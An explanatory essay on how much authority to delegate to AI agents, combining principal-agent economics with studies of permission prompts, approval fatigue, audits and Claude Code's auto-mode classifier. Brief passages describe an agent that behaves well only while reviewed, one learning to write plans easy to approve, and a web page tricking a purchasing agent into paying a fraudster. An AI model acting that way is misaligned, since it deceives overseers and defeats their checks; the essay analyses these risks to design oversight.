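Suppose the shop owner and an employee are looking for a new supplier. Her favourite would be worth £100 to her, and the employee's favourite would be worth £80 to her on average. If p is her chance of being well informed and q is his, her effort costs her £60 × p² in a quiet month and £140 × p² in a busy one, and his effort is such that q = 1 − p. In the quiet month, each has a 50% chance of being well informed, and she gains £55 on average after subtracting the cost of her effort. In the busy month, her chance falls to 10%, his rises to 90%, and she gains £73. The employee now makes the real choice 81% of the time instead of 25%, and she is better off because he searches harder when he expects to get his way.

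Aghion and Tirole prove that the best organisation always gives the principal more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise. Being overloaded makes her promise not to check their work credible, which encourages them. If she had fewer subordinates, they wouldn't believe the promise, because she would have time to check and would gain by doing so.

This benefit may not carry over to AI agents, because it depends on the agent working harder when it expects approval. If an AI agent were well informed 90% of the time regardless of what she did, her gain would fall from about £75 in the quiet month to £73 in the busy month. The loss is small because their interests are close. If the agent's favourite were worth only £20 to her, her gain would fall from £46 to £30.

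Urgency also gives the agent more real authority. Suppose the owner wants to stock a Christmas product, and the agent's choice would earn 80% as much per day as her favourite. Each day she spends looking gives her a 10% chance of finding her favourite, but loses a day's sales. On average, another day of looking adds 2% of the favourite's daily earnings (10% of the extra 20%) for each day left to sell, and loses the 80% she would have earned that day. Looking is therefore worthwhile only if more than 40 days are left. With fewer, she should approve the agent's choice without checking.

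### Anthropic's study of permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user to allow or refuse each command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) explains why the company replaced most of these prompts for many customers with a classifier that automatically allows or blocks commands.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it did no harm, since only the text had changed.) The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%:

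| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Adding a tester's review after the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

If the reviewer in the accounts department caught only 13.6% of wrong payments, each review would save an average of 0.02 × 0.136 × $1,000 = $2.72 and take $5 worth of her time. The company would do better to let the agent pay without review, even if she answered instantly. Her review would be worth the time only if she caught at least 25% of wrong payments, or if a wrong payment cost the company at least about $1,840. If a classifier as good as Anthropic's screened the payments first, each review would save about 11 cents.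 Payments may be easier or harder to check than commands, so the company would have to measure its own reviewers.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop fits what researchers call approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as requests accumulate. But each tester saw only one planted dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have approved requests more quickly from the start.

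Anthropic also reports that its users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. The 97% is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve that many if 3% of prompts were bad. Even approving without reading can be sensible if bad commands are rare enough, as the stop-checking threshold implies. The gap between prompts and plans is stronger evidence, but people also reject plans because they prefer another approach, which is theirs to decide. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.

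Anthropic was studying a change to its own product, and it benefits if agents can work for hours without stopping. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a destructive command and may have looked less carefully than a user would. But they knew they were in a study, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made them easier to catch. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the study, which a full comparison would need.

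The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is much weaker evidence than the experiment with planted commands. Users chose their own mode, so people with riskier projects may have preferred one of them. A model graded the harm, and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions.

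### What independent studies have found

Smaller studies by outside researchers also find that people approve many actions they should refuse. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to each approve or refuse 12 requests from an AI agent. Half the requests broke the user's instructions. In one, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copied raw invoice data into a file and asked to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who sees only that step.

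The volunteers saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of their combined effect | 24% | 14% | 33 seconds |

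Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The further gain from the summary could be due to chance, and Hossain and colleagues didn't register their analysis in advance. Even with the short description, the volunteers caught 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's study. Reviewers have far more reason to look closely when half the requests are unsafe, so the 45% probably overstates how well people would do in ordinary use.

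Mistaken refusals also matter. If the accounts department switched from the short description to the summary and got the same changes in behaviour, the extra catches would save about $6 per payment, but the extra mistaken refusals would cost about $11, using the earlier figure of $200 to sort out each one. A reviewer who rarely saw a bad payment might not become as suspicious.

Asking people for approval less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action and saw 18 prompts. Another group first set rules to allow, ask about or forbid four types of action, and saw about 11. The second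 group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Most of their rules were "ask", and they approved, at a prompt, 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. The two arrangements differed in other ways, so having fewer prompts may not have caused the difference.

Changes over months are harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents on GitHub. The reviewers approved 30.1% of the agents' code changes in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between their first tenth of reviews and their last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

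Yu and colleagues think that habit explains this better than justified trust does, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would also earn more approvals and fewer comments. The researchers did not measure whether the agents' code improved, and they acknowledge that it may have.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running commands or reading sensitive files, without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Reviewing the code doesn't protect against a command that deletes data while the agent is working. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, so the approval prompts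 they still got did not make up for the added autonomy.

Some approvals are uninformed because the prompt contains too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions went through automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. A request to run a program called setup.py looks routine, but whoever approves it allows everything the program does, and reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't reveal what that is.

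These approvals can also mislead the agent. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a preference. Software that learned from such approvals to stop asking would be acting on a standing permission that the person may never have meant to give.

### Whether overseeing agents erodes the ability to oversee

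Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Reviewers need to know the work well, keep track of what the agent is doing, and be willing to doubt it. But they practise the work less as agents take it over, and they get used to accepting proposals that are usually right. This leaves them poorly prepared to catch a rare, serious mistake. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar argument about automation in general.

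Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success, a tired reviewer's approval counts as much as a careful reviewer's, and an agent could learn to write confident, simplified plans that are easy to approve.

The evidence is strongest for automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong, which researchers have found in many settings. It is weaker for the claim that supervising agents destroys skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no new data, and much of the evidence it cites concerns people who use AI to do a task, not people who supervise agents. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which Mitchell and colleagues call initial evidence. The study doesn't show that these people would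 become worse at spotting a bad payment. Other evidence comes from developers who say they feel distant from code they must review.

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study happened within single sessions, so it more likely reflects tiredness, or a growing expectation that the next prompt would be harmless, than a loss of skill. Rest might reverse those effects, but it would not restore lost skill. To show a loss of skill, researchers would have to measure the same people's catch rates over months and compare them with the rates of people who kept doing the work by hand.

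Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions partway through a plan. But some people seem to adapt by changing how they supervise. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's records of millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often and also interrupted the agent more often. It is unknown whether they interrupted at the right moments.

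If skill does fade, the company has to count the cost of maintaining it. Suppose the reviewer in the accounts department handles 100 payments a week, and her catch rate would fall from 60% to 50% without practice. That drop would cost the company $200 a week, so it would be worth having her spend up to about three hours a week processing payments without the AI, if that kept her skill up. Full delegation saves the review time but may leave nobody able to check a sample of payments or take over when the agent fails.

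### Four tests of a reviewer

A company can learn whether a reviewer's approval means anything by planting errors. The accounts department could mix 20 wrong payments in with the genuine ones and have its software block them whatever the reviewer decides. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would stop about 12, and one at the break-even rate of 25% would stop about five. If the company counts nine or more as a pass, it will misjudge either reviewer about one time in 20. The test takes about $100 worth of the reviewer's time. If the catch rate were 13.6%, ending the reviews would save $2.28 per payment, or $2,280 a month on 1,000 monthly payments, before counting any reduction in delay.

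The planted errors should be rare, because a reviewer who keeps finding them will look harder than usual. Planting 20 errors among 2,000 payments would raise the share of wrong payments from 2% to about 3%. The planted errors should also resemble the agent's actual mistakes, including ones that a reviewer can notice only by comparing a payment with an earlier step. If a classifier screens the payments first, the company should plant errors that get past it, since those are the only ones the reviewer would normally see.

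Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often the principal overrules the agent. They caution that an agent may avoid proposing what it expects her to refuse, so a low count can mean that she has strong influence. A high count may include many wrong overrides, so the company also has to check whether the overrides were right. If 2% of payments are wrong, and a reviewer stops 60% of those and 1% of the correct ones, she overrides about 2.2% of payments, and about 55% of her overrides are right. If she refused the same share of payments at random, only about 2% of her overrides would be right.

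Reading time is easier to collect, and it should rise with the length and difficulty of the material. At 250 words a minute, a 2,000-word contract takes eight minutes to read, so a reviewer who approves it in 20 seconds hasn't read it. The company should record how long the reviewer actively works on the document, because the time from request to approval includes time spent waiting in the queue. Among the GitHub reviewers, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while they left fewer comments. A long reading time doesn't prove that the reviewer understood the document, so this measure can only identify checks that weren't real.

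The company can also withhold the AI's recommendation in a sample of cases and compare her decisions with those she makes on similar cases when she sees it. If she reaches the right answer alone in 70% of the cases that the AI gets wrong, but in only 40% when she sees its recommendation, the recommendation is misleading her, and deciding before she sees it should help. If she gets 40% right either way, she lacks the skill or information to catch those mistakes, and deciding first would not help. Repeating the test every few months would show whether her own ability is declining, which the argument about skill loss lacks evidence for.

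Mitchell and colleagues recommend using missed errors to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use to rate employees. Reviewers who knew their reading time counted could leave the page open without reading it.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some software for screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, people must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, intervene, and disregard, override or reverse what it produces. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according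 to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). An agent that pays a shop's suppliers would probably not count as high-risk, and neither would most coding agents.

Article 14 mainly concerns what overseers are able to do and sets no minimum catch rate. Anthropic's testers could have refused every dangerous command, but they refused 13.6%. It is unclear whether a regulator would call such oversight effective. Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules of this sort barely address whether people can realistically meet them at each decision. A company could plant errors to show that its overseers notice anomalies, and have them make some decisions without the AI's advice to show how much automation bias affects them.

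Knowing the risks may not be enough to make overseers review actions closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

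## Setting what the AI may decide alone

A company that finds its reviewers catch few errors can give the agent a mandate, the set of decisions it may take alone, and keep the rest for people. Economists call this set the delegation set, and Bengt Holmström began the theory of it in the late 1970s. He pointed out that any rules a principal (the person delegating) commits to have the same outcome as letting the agent choose freely from some list of options, which may have to include lotteries. A shop owner who delegates payments to an agent therefore loses nothing by asking only which payments to allow.

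### The best limit in the standard model

Melumad and Shibano (1991) showed that in the standard model the owner does best to allow every payment up to 1 − b, where b is the agent's bias. If 1 stands for £1,000 and the bias is £100, she should let the agent pay anything up to £900.

An agent with that limit pays £900 whenever the right deposit is above £800. The right deposit in those cases averages £900, so the limit is also her own best guess. With a higher limit, the agent would overpay too often, and with a lower one, it would underpay too many suppliers who need a large deposit. When some deposits are more common than others, as a rule of thumb, the limit should still equal the average right payment among the cases in which the agent hits it.

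The agent's error is b until the limit binds, which happens in a share 2b of cases. In those cases the error ranges evenly from b too much to b too little, so the average loss there is only b²/3. The owner's total loss is

b²(1 − 2b) + 2b × b²/3 = b²(1 − 4b/3).

For a bias of 0.1, the loss is 0.0087, compared with 0.01 under unlimited delegation. If a £100 error costs the shop £4, as before, the limit saves 53p per deposit. It saves much more when the bias is large:

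| Agent's bias | Best limit | Cost per deposit, no limit | Cost per deposit, best limit | Least it can cost with any amount of talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | £950 | £1.00 | £0.93 | £6.33 |
| £100 | £900 | £4.00 | £3.47 | £12.00 |
| £200 | £800 | £16.00 | £11.73 | £21.33 |
| £300 | £700 | £36.00 | £21.60 | £28.00 |
| £400 | £600 | £64.00 | £29.87 | £32.00 |

Delegation with the right limit does at least as well as any amount of conversation. The gap between the last two columns is b(1 − 2b)²/3, which stays positive until the bias reaches £500. At that point the best limit is £500, the agent always pays it, and the owner would do just as well setting the deposit herself.

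### Why exceptions undo a limit

The theory assumes that an agent at its limit pays £900 and cannot argue for £950. Arve and Honryo (2015), in *Delegation and Communication*, model an agent that can make that case. It either decides within its mandate or shows the owner the true figure, after which they settle the payment together. The joint decision gives a payment of x + ab, where a is the agent's say in that decision, from 0 if the owner alone decides to 1 if the agent always gets its way.

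Suppose the agent has a £300 bias, a £700 limit and a 95% say in any talks with the owner. Whenever the right deposit is above £415, it does better by opening talks than by paying £700. The limit no longer restrains it on those deposits, and the owner pays £285 too much for each. Arve and Honryo prove that once talks are always possible, the only equilibrium mandates are so small that the agent brings every decision to her. Her cost is then £32.49 per deposit. If she could refuse to talk, the limit would keep it to £21.60. An owner who rarely turns down a well-argued request is close to this case, and an AI agent can produce a well-argued request for every payment.

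Discussing the decision with the agent works better for her when she has more control over the outcome. If the agent's bias is £100, deciding jointly is better for her than setting a £900 limit, unless the agreed deposit is more than 93% of the way from her preferred amount to the agent's. If she sees the evidence and then decides alone, she pays exactly the right deposit every time, ignoring the value of her time.

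Her time isn't free, so Arve and Honryo add a principal who is available to talk only with some probability, and who then decides alone. The agent asks for a talk when the right deposit is above its limit, and pays the limit if she is busy. The best limit is 1 − b/√(1 − α), where α is the chance that she is available. (A different formula applies when she is almost always available.) With a £100 bias:

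| Chance that she is available | Best limit | Cost per deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £900 | £3.47 |
| 50% | £859 | £3.36 |
| 75% | £800 | £3.20 |
| 90% | £684 | £2.89 |
| 96% | £500 | £2.40 |
| 100% | £0 | none |

The mandate shrinks as she becomes easier to reach, because a lower limit leads the agent to bring her more cases. Each additional hour of availability is therefore worth more than the one before. With a £900 limit, being available helps only with the tenth of deposits above £900, but with a £500 limit it helps with half of them. In mathematical terms, her payoff is convex in her availability. (The payoff formula in Arve and Honryo's proof leaves out a term, but the result still holds when the term is restored.)

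An owner with two identical agents should therefore treat them differently. The two would cost her £6.71 per pair of deposits if she were available to each half the time, but £3.47 if she always talked to one and never to the other. Arve and Honryo describe this as full delegation, but the agent she never talks to still has its £900 limit.

Their model counts her time only as a limit on whom she can talk to. Always talking to one agent saves £3.47 per deposit, so if her time costs 80p a minute, it is worth it only if each talk takes less than about four minutes. If talks take longer, and nothing else she does depends on the answer, she should give both agents a £900 limit and talk to neither. Being hard to reach then helps by making her refusal to discuss exceptions believable. Building the limit into the payment software would have the same effect.

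### What a veto adds

Dessein found that an owner's veto over an agent's proposals is usually harmful unless their conflict of interest is extreme. Although the owner can always choose not to use the veto, the agent changes its proposals to suit it.

Suppose the supplier gets a standard £500 whenever the owner vetoes a payment, and the agent prefers to pay £100 more than the right deposit. If it proposes £550, she infers that the right deposit is £450, which is closer to £500, so she vetoes. In one equilibrium, the agent settles for £500 whenever the right deposit is between £400 and £600, and proposes £900 when it is between £600 and £800. She accepts the £900 because the right deposit in those cases averages £700, so £500 would be just as far off. The average cost is £6.13 per deposit, compared with £4.00 if she had no veto.

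Mylovanov (2004), in *Veto-Based Delegation*, shows that the problem disappears if she can choose what happens after a veto. If a vetoed payment becomes £900 instead of £500, the agent proposes the sum it prefers up to £900. If the right figure is £600 and the agent proposes £700, she approves it because a veto would raise the payment to £900. The outcome is the same as with the £900 limit. Mylovanov proves that, under certain conditions, the right default lets a veto achieve anything a mandate can.

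The default has to be fixed in advance for this to work. If she could replace £700 with any figure she liked, she would pay £600, and the agent would start to pad its proposals. Mylovanov's result requires that she have almost no discretion after a veto. This matters for approval screens, many of which let the reviewer edit a proposal as well as approve or reject it. Editing is useful if she knows something the agent doesn't. Otherwise, it gives a biased agent a reason to ask for too much.

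*Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* reaches the opposite conclusion. It finds that keeping a veto is better than delegating, however far the two sides' interests diverge, if the veto deters the agent from proposing enough of the bad projects it would otherwise carry out. This would help with an AI agent only if its training or instructions made it respond to the prospect of refusal.

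Dessein's result assumes that the principal knows the agent's bias and that the agent knows the facts better than she does. Both assumptions are doubtful for a purchasing agent. It reads suppliers' web pages that the owner never sees, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, so it may act on information she would have rejected. A page that tricked the agent into paying a fraudster would create the extreme conflict for which Dessein makes an exception. In the example, the veto with a £500 default costs £2.13 more per deposit than no veto. If the owner would stop 60% of fraudulent payments, each of which would otherwise lose her £500, the veto is worth having once more than about 0.7% of payments are fraudulent, before counting her time.

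### Limits for an agent whose bias is unknown

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that a badly specified objective can pull an AI agent's choices away from what its users want, even though most present agents have no hidden agenda. The owner is therefore unlikely to know the size of the bias. If it is equally likely to be £50 or £150, the best limit is £888, and the cost is £4.16 per deposit, compared with £3.47 if she knew the bias was £100. The best limit is £1,000 minus the square root of the average squared bias, so a small chance of a large bias lowers it more than the average bias would suggest. If she doesn't know the direction of the bias either, she also needs a minimum. An agent that may pay £100 too much or too little should be allowed anything from £100 to £900.

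She may also not know how often large deposits come up. *Delegation without Priors* studies an owner who wants to minimize her worst-case loss. A fixed limit doesn't help her when the bias is below £500, because there is always some deposit below the limit on which the agent overpays by its full bias. She should either delegate without a limit or, if the bias is above £500, set the payment herself. A limit chosen partly at random does better, but by less than a penny for a £100 bias. For a £500 bias, it reduces the worst-case cost from £100 to about £67. Under that rule, the agent may always pay £408, may never pay between £408 and £592, and is sometimes allowed a range of larger payments. The gap stops the agent from raising its payments a little each time. The same rule is best if she knows only the largest bias the agent could have.

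A budget across many decisions can help more than a limit on each. McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), in *Prior-Free Delegation*, review work by Frankel (2014), who found that an owner unsure of the agent's preferences does best with budgets, quotas or rankings that link decisions together. Suppose the agent must divide exactly £5,000 in deposits among ten suppliers. An agent biased towards overpaying every supplier by the same amount can't do so, and instead pays the most to those that need the most. The only remaining errors come from the total being too large or too small, and they cost about £3.33 per deposit whatever the size of the bias. With a £300 bias, a separate limit on each deposit would cost £21.60 per deposit. But an agent that favours one supplier can still give it the other nine's money. McGovern and colleagues also find that linking decisions gains nothing when the owner knows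 the agent's preferences and is unsure only about the circumstances the agent will face.

### A mandate for a purchasing agent

Delegating only certain types of decisions demands less of the agent than delegating everything. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that a principal should be willing to delegate every decision only if the agent's values are nearly identical to hers. A capable agent with somewhat different values can still be worth trusting with particular decisions.

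Suppose the shop owner wants an AI agent to buy stock and supplies. She can sort orders by what a mistake would cost, whether she could undo it, and whether she knows something the agent doesn't. A wrong order loses her 20% of its price if she can return the goods and the full price if she can't. The agent gets 2% of orders wrong with suppliers it has used before and 10% with new ones. She stops 60% of the wrong orders she reviews. Each review costs her £4 for five minutes of her time and £2 for the delay, or £6 in total.

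The consultation rule then gives the spending limit for each type of order. For returnable goods from a familiar supplier, a review saves 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.24%, of the price, so it is worth £6 only for orders above £2,500. The other limits follow in the same way:

| | Returnable goods | Goods that can't go back |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar supplier | £2,500 | £500 |
| New supplier | £500 | £100 |

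Under these limits, the agent asks a person about any order above £900, whereas the agent in the standard model would spend only £900. Asking is worthwhile for large orders because the harm from a mistake grows with the price, while the time a review takes hardly does.

In a typical month, the agent places 200 orders:

| Type of order | Orders | Average price | What one review saves |
|---|---|---|---|
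| Familiar supplier, returnable | 150 | £300 | £0.72 |
| Familiar supplier, not returnable, within the limit | 20 | £200 | £2.40 |
| Familiar supplier, not returnable, above the limit | 10 | £1,000 | £12.00 |
| New supplier, returnable, within the limit | 12 | £200 | £2.40 |
| New supplier, not returnable, above the limit | 8 | £400 | £24.00 |

Reviewing all 200 orders would cost £1,200 and save about £497. Under the mandate, she reviews 18 orders for £108 and saves £312.

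The limit should be lower for orders that depend on something only she knows. If only she knows what the next window display will look like, the agent may get one display order in five wrong, and the limit for returnable display goods falls to £250. The agent should always refer a supplier's new bank details to her, since a mistake would repeat with every payment.

She also needs a limit on the total. An agent allowed £500 per order could split a £900 order in two, or a fraudulent web page could lead it to place 100 orders in a minute and lose £50,000. Counting all orders from one supplier in a week as a single order deals with the splitting. A monthly ceiling of £5,000 on goods that the agent orders alone and that can't be returned limits the loss from many separate orders. She should set that figure at a loss the shop could survive.

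*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes that an agent act inside its mandate, ask at the boundary, and escalate or do nothing outside it. The less certain the agent is that an action is allowed, and the more serious the action, the more readily it should stop. The shop's figures give such a threshold. If a review costs £6 and catches 60% of mistakes, the agent should act alone only if it is at least 90% sure it is right when a mistake would lose £100, 99% sure when it would lose £1,000, and 99.9% sure when it would lose £10,000. Since language models often misjudge their own accuracy, she should base these percentages on the agent's record with similar orders.

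She also has to decide what the agent does when an order falls outside its mandate and she doesn't answer. For most orders, doing nothing is the safe choice, but she could let the agent take a temporary step, such as reserving goods for a day without paying. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) makes a similar distinction for software that defends against hackers, which might contain an attack on its own but need a person's confirmation before changing security policy permanently. It also holds that an agent should work within its policy and never write it, so her agent should have no way to raise its own limits.

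### Widening the mandate on evidence

The limits should rise as the agent's record improves. If its error rate with familiar suppliers fell from 2% to 1%, the limit on goods that can't be returned would double to £1,000. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call this graduated autonomy in a report on AI agents that accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities. They write that greater autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default". They recommend that developers use data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements, and that the organisations using it match the level of oversight to each action's risk, reversibility and complexity.

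Published guidance agrees on much of this, according to their survey. Singapore's framework for AI agents calls for human approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything the user has designated for approval. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks entirely. Microsoft argues for escalating only higher-impact or uncertain actions, and Anthropic warns of approval fatigue. Google Cloud calls for "agent undo stacks", which group actions so that a person can reverse them together. In the shop example, making an order reversible would move it to the returnable column and raise its limit fivefold.

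None of this guidance, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, sets an error rate at which an agent should get more freedom. The shop's limits do, so it matters whether errors are counted before or after the owner corrects them. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) argues that the decision to give an agent more freedom should rest on its success rate before anyone corrects its work. If the owner catches 60% of its errors, an agent that is wrong 2% of the time appears to be wrong only 0.8% of the time. Using the lower figure would raise the £500 limit to £1,250, even though the apparent improvement came from her own checking.

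She also needs enough cases. After 300 orders without a mistake, she can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, provided her checks are careful enough to find errors. At 180 orders a month from familiar suppliers, that takes less than two months. With 20 orders a month from new suppliers, she would need three months to show that the rate there is below even 5%. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a user who delegates only where the evidence shows with high confidence that errors are small. Under that rule, what she learns depends on what she has already delegated, so an agent may stay restricted in an area where it is reliable because it is never tried there. Letting it handle a few small orders of each kind would avoid this.

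Narrowing the agent's mandate should take less evidence than widening it, because an agent with too wide a mandate can lose a lot of money quickly. If its error rate were 2%, it would make three or more mistakes in 50 orders only about 8% of the time, so three mistakes in 50 orders are reason enough to halve its limits while she investigates. A new version of the model should also start with lower limits, because the record comes from the old version.

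A good record is weakest as evidence when an agent behaves differently if it expects to be checked. Bengio and colleagues say their companion report covers agents that malfunction or are compromised or misused, but not agents that work as designed but pursue the wrong goals. Such an agent could earn wide authority by ordering sensibly while the owner reviewed everything. She can guard against this by still checking a random sample of the orders it places alone, without telling it which ones, and by keeping the monthly ceiling however good its record becomes.

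## Saving or replacing human attention

The shop owner's mandate cuts her reviews from 200 orders a month to 18 by letting the agent act alone on the rest. She can also save attention while keeping more of the checks. She could review the agent's plans instead of its individual steps, answer its questions in batches, check a sample of its work afterwards, have another AI model review the work, hire help, or give the agent less to do.

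### Plans and batches

Claude Code has a plan mode, in which the agent reads files and proposes what to do but normally can't edit the user's files until she approves. According to Anthropic's documentation, she can edit the plan or send it back. After approving it, she can check each edit herself or leave the checking to software. GitHub describes a similar routine for its Copilot agent, in which the user agrees on a plan and then lets the agent run alone, with an optional cap on how many times it continues.

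Suppose a task has 40 steps that need approval. Reviewing them at 20 seconds each takes the user about 13 minutes, while reading the plan takes five. Suppose also that half of the agent's harmful mistakes come from misunderstanding the request and half from carrying out the plan, and that only the first kind can be seen in the plan. A user who spots 60% of the mistakes in the plan then stops 30% of all harmful mistakes. To stop as many by reviewing each step, she would need more than twice the catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers. Rejecting a bad plan also avoids wasted work. But half of the harmful mistakes don't appear in the plan, so the steps need another safeguard.

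Batching saves the time a reviewer spends recalling what each request is about. Take the accounts department reviewer again, and suppose this recall takes her two extra minutes per payment and payments arrive every ten minutes. If she waits until she has 12 and recalls the context once, she saves 22 minutes of her time, worth $22. But the payments wait about 990 minutes longer in total, which costs $495 at $0.50 a minute. Batching saves money only if an hour's delay costs less than about $1.33 per payment. Bills due at the end of the month easily meet that condition, but a question that leaves an agent idle until she answers does not.

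### Auditing a sample

An audit checks some of an agent's decisions after the agent has acted, so it doesn't delay the work. If 300 randomly chosen decisions contain no mistakes, the error rate is below 1% with about 95% confidence, because an agent that got 1% wrong would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing. The same 300 checks are enough whether the agent has made 10,000 decisions or a million, which makes audits attractive when output is growing.

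Very low error rates are much harder to establish:

| Error rate to rule out | Checks needed, if none finds a mistake | Reviewer's time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |

An audit can therefore show that an agent is good enough for routine payments, but it can't realistically show that a disaster is rarer than one in 10,000. If the auditor finds one mistake in the 300 checks, the company can rule out only error rates above about 1.6%, and if the auditor finds two, only rates above about 2.1%. If the auditor notices only 60% of mistakes and finds none, the company can rule out only rates above about 1.7%.

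The calculation also requires a random sample and independent errors. Suppose the auditor checks 300 consecutive payments, ten to each of 30 suppliers, and the agent's typical mistake is to record the wrong bank account. All ten payments to a supplier are then right or wrong together, so she has in effect made only 30 checks and can rule out only error rates above about 10%. Drawing the 300 at random from a year's payments largely solves this problem for that year. The sample is weaker evidence about next year, when a new invoice format or a new version of the model could cause many mistakes at once.

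Audits find mistakes only after they happen. With 1,000 payments a month and 2% of them wrong, a sample of 300 would include about six wrong payments, and a reviewer who catches 60% would find about four of them. Reviewing every payment beforehand would stop about 12. An audit works best when errors are rare or the company can reverse them. In this example it costs $1,500, compared with $5,000 for reviewing every payment.

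In software, developers already merge many of AI agents' changes without a recorded human review. In Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, 44.3% of the 230 agent-written pull requests that developers merged in May and June 2026 had no human reviewer. The sample is small, and a developer may have read the code without GitHub recording it. Auditing some of those changes would take much less time than reviewing all of them.

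### How Claude Code's automatic reviewer works

An AI reviewer can check every action before it happens. Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, handles each action in a fixed order. Leaving out a few exceptions, the steps in Anthropic's documentation are:

1. If the user has written a rule that allows, forbids or requires a prompt for the action, the rule applies. Auto mode sets aside rules so broad that they would allow almost anything.
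2. Claude may read files and edit those in its working folder without a review.
3. A classifier, which is a separate AI model, reviews everything else, including most commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

By default, the classifier blocks actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage, sending sensitive data to outsiders, and merging code that no person has approved. If the user tells Claude not to publish its changes, the classifier should also block any attempt to do so until she lifts the ban. To permit a dangerous action, she has to name it specifically, and her permission normally covers it only once. If the classifier fails to return an answer, the action doesn't run.

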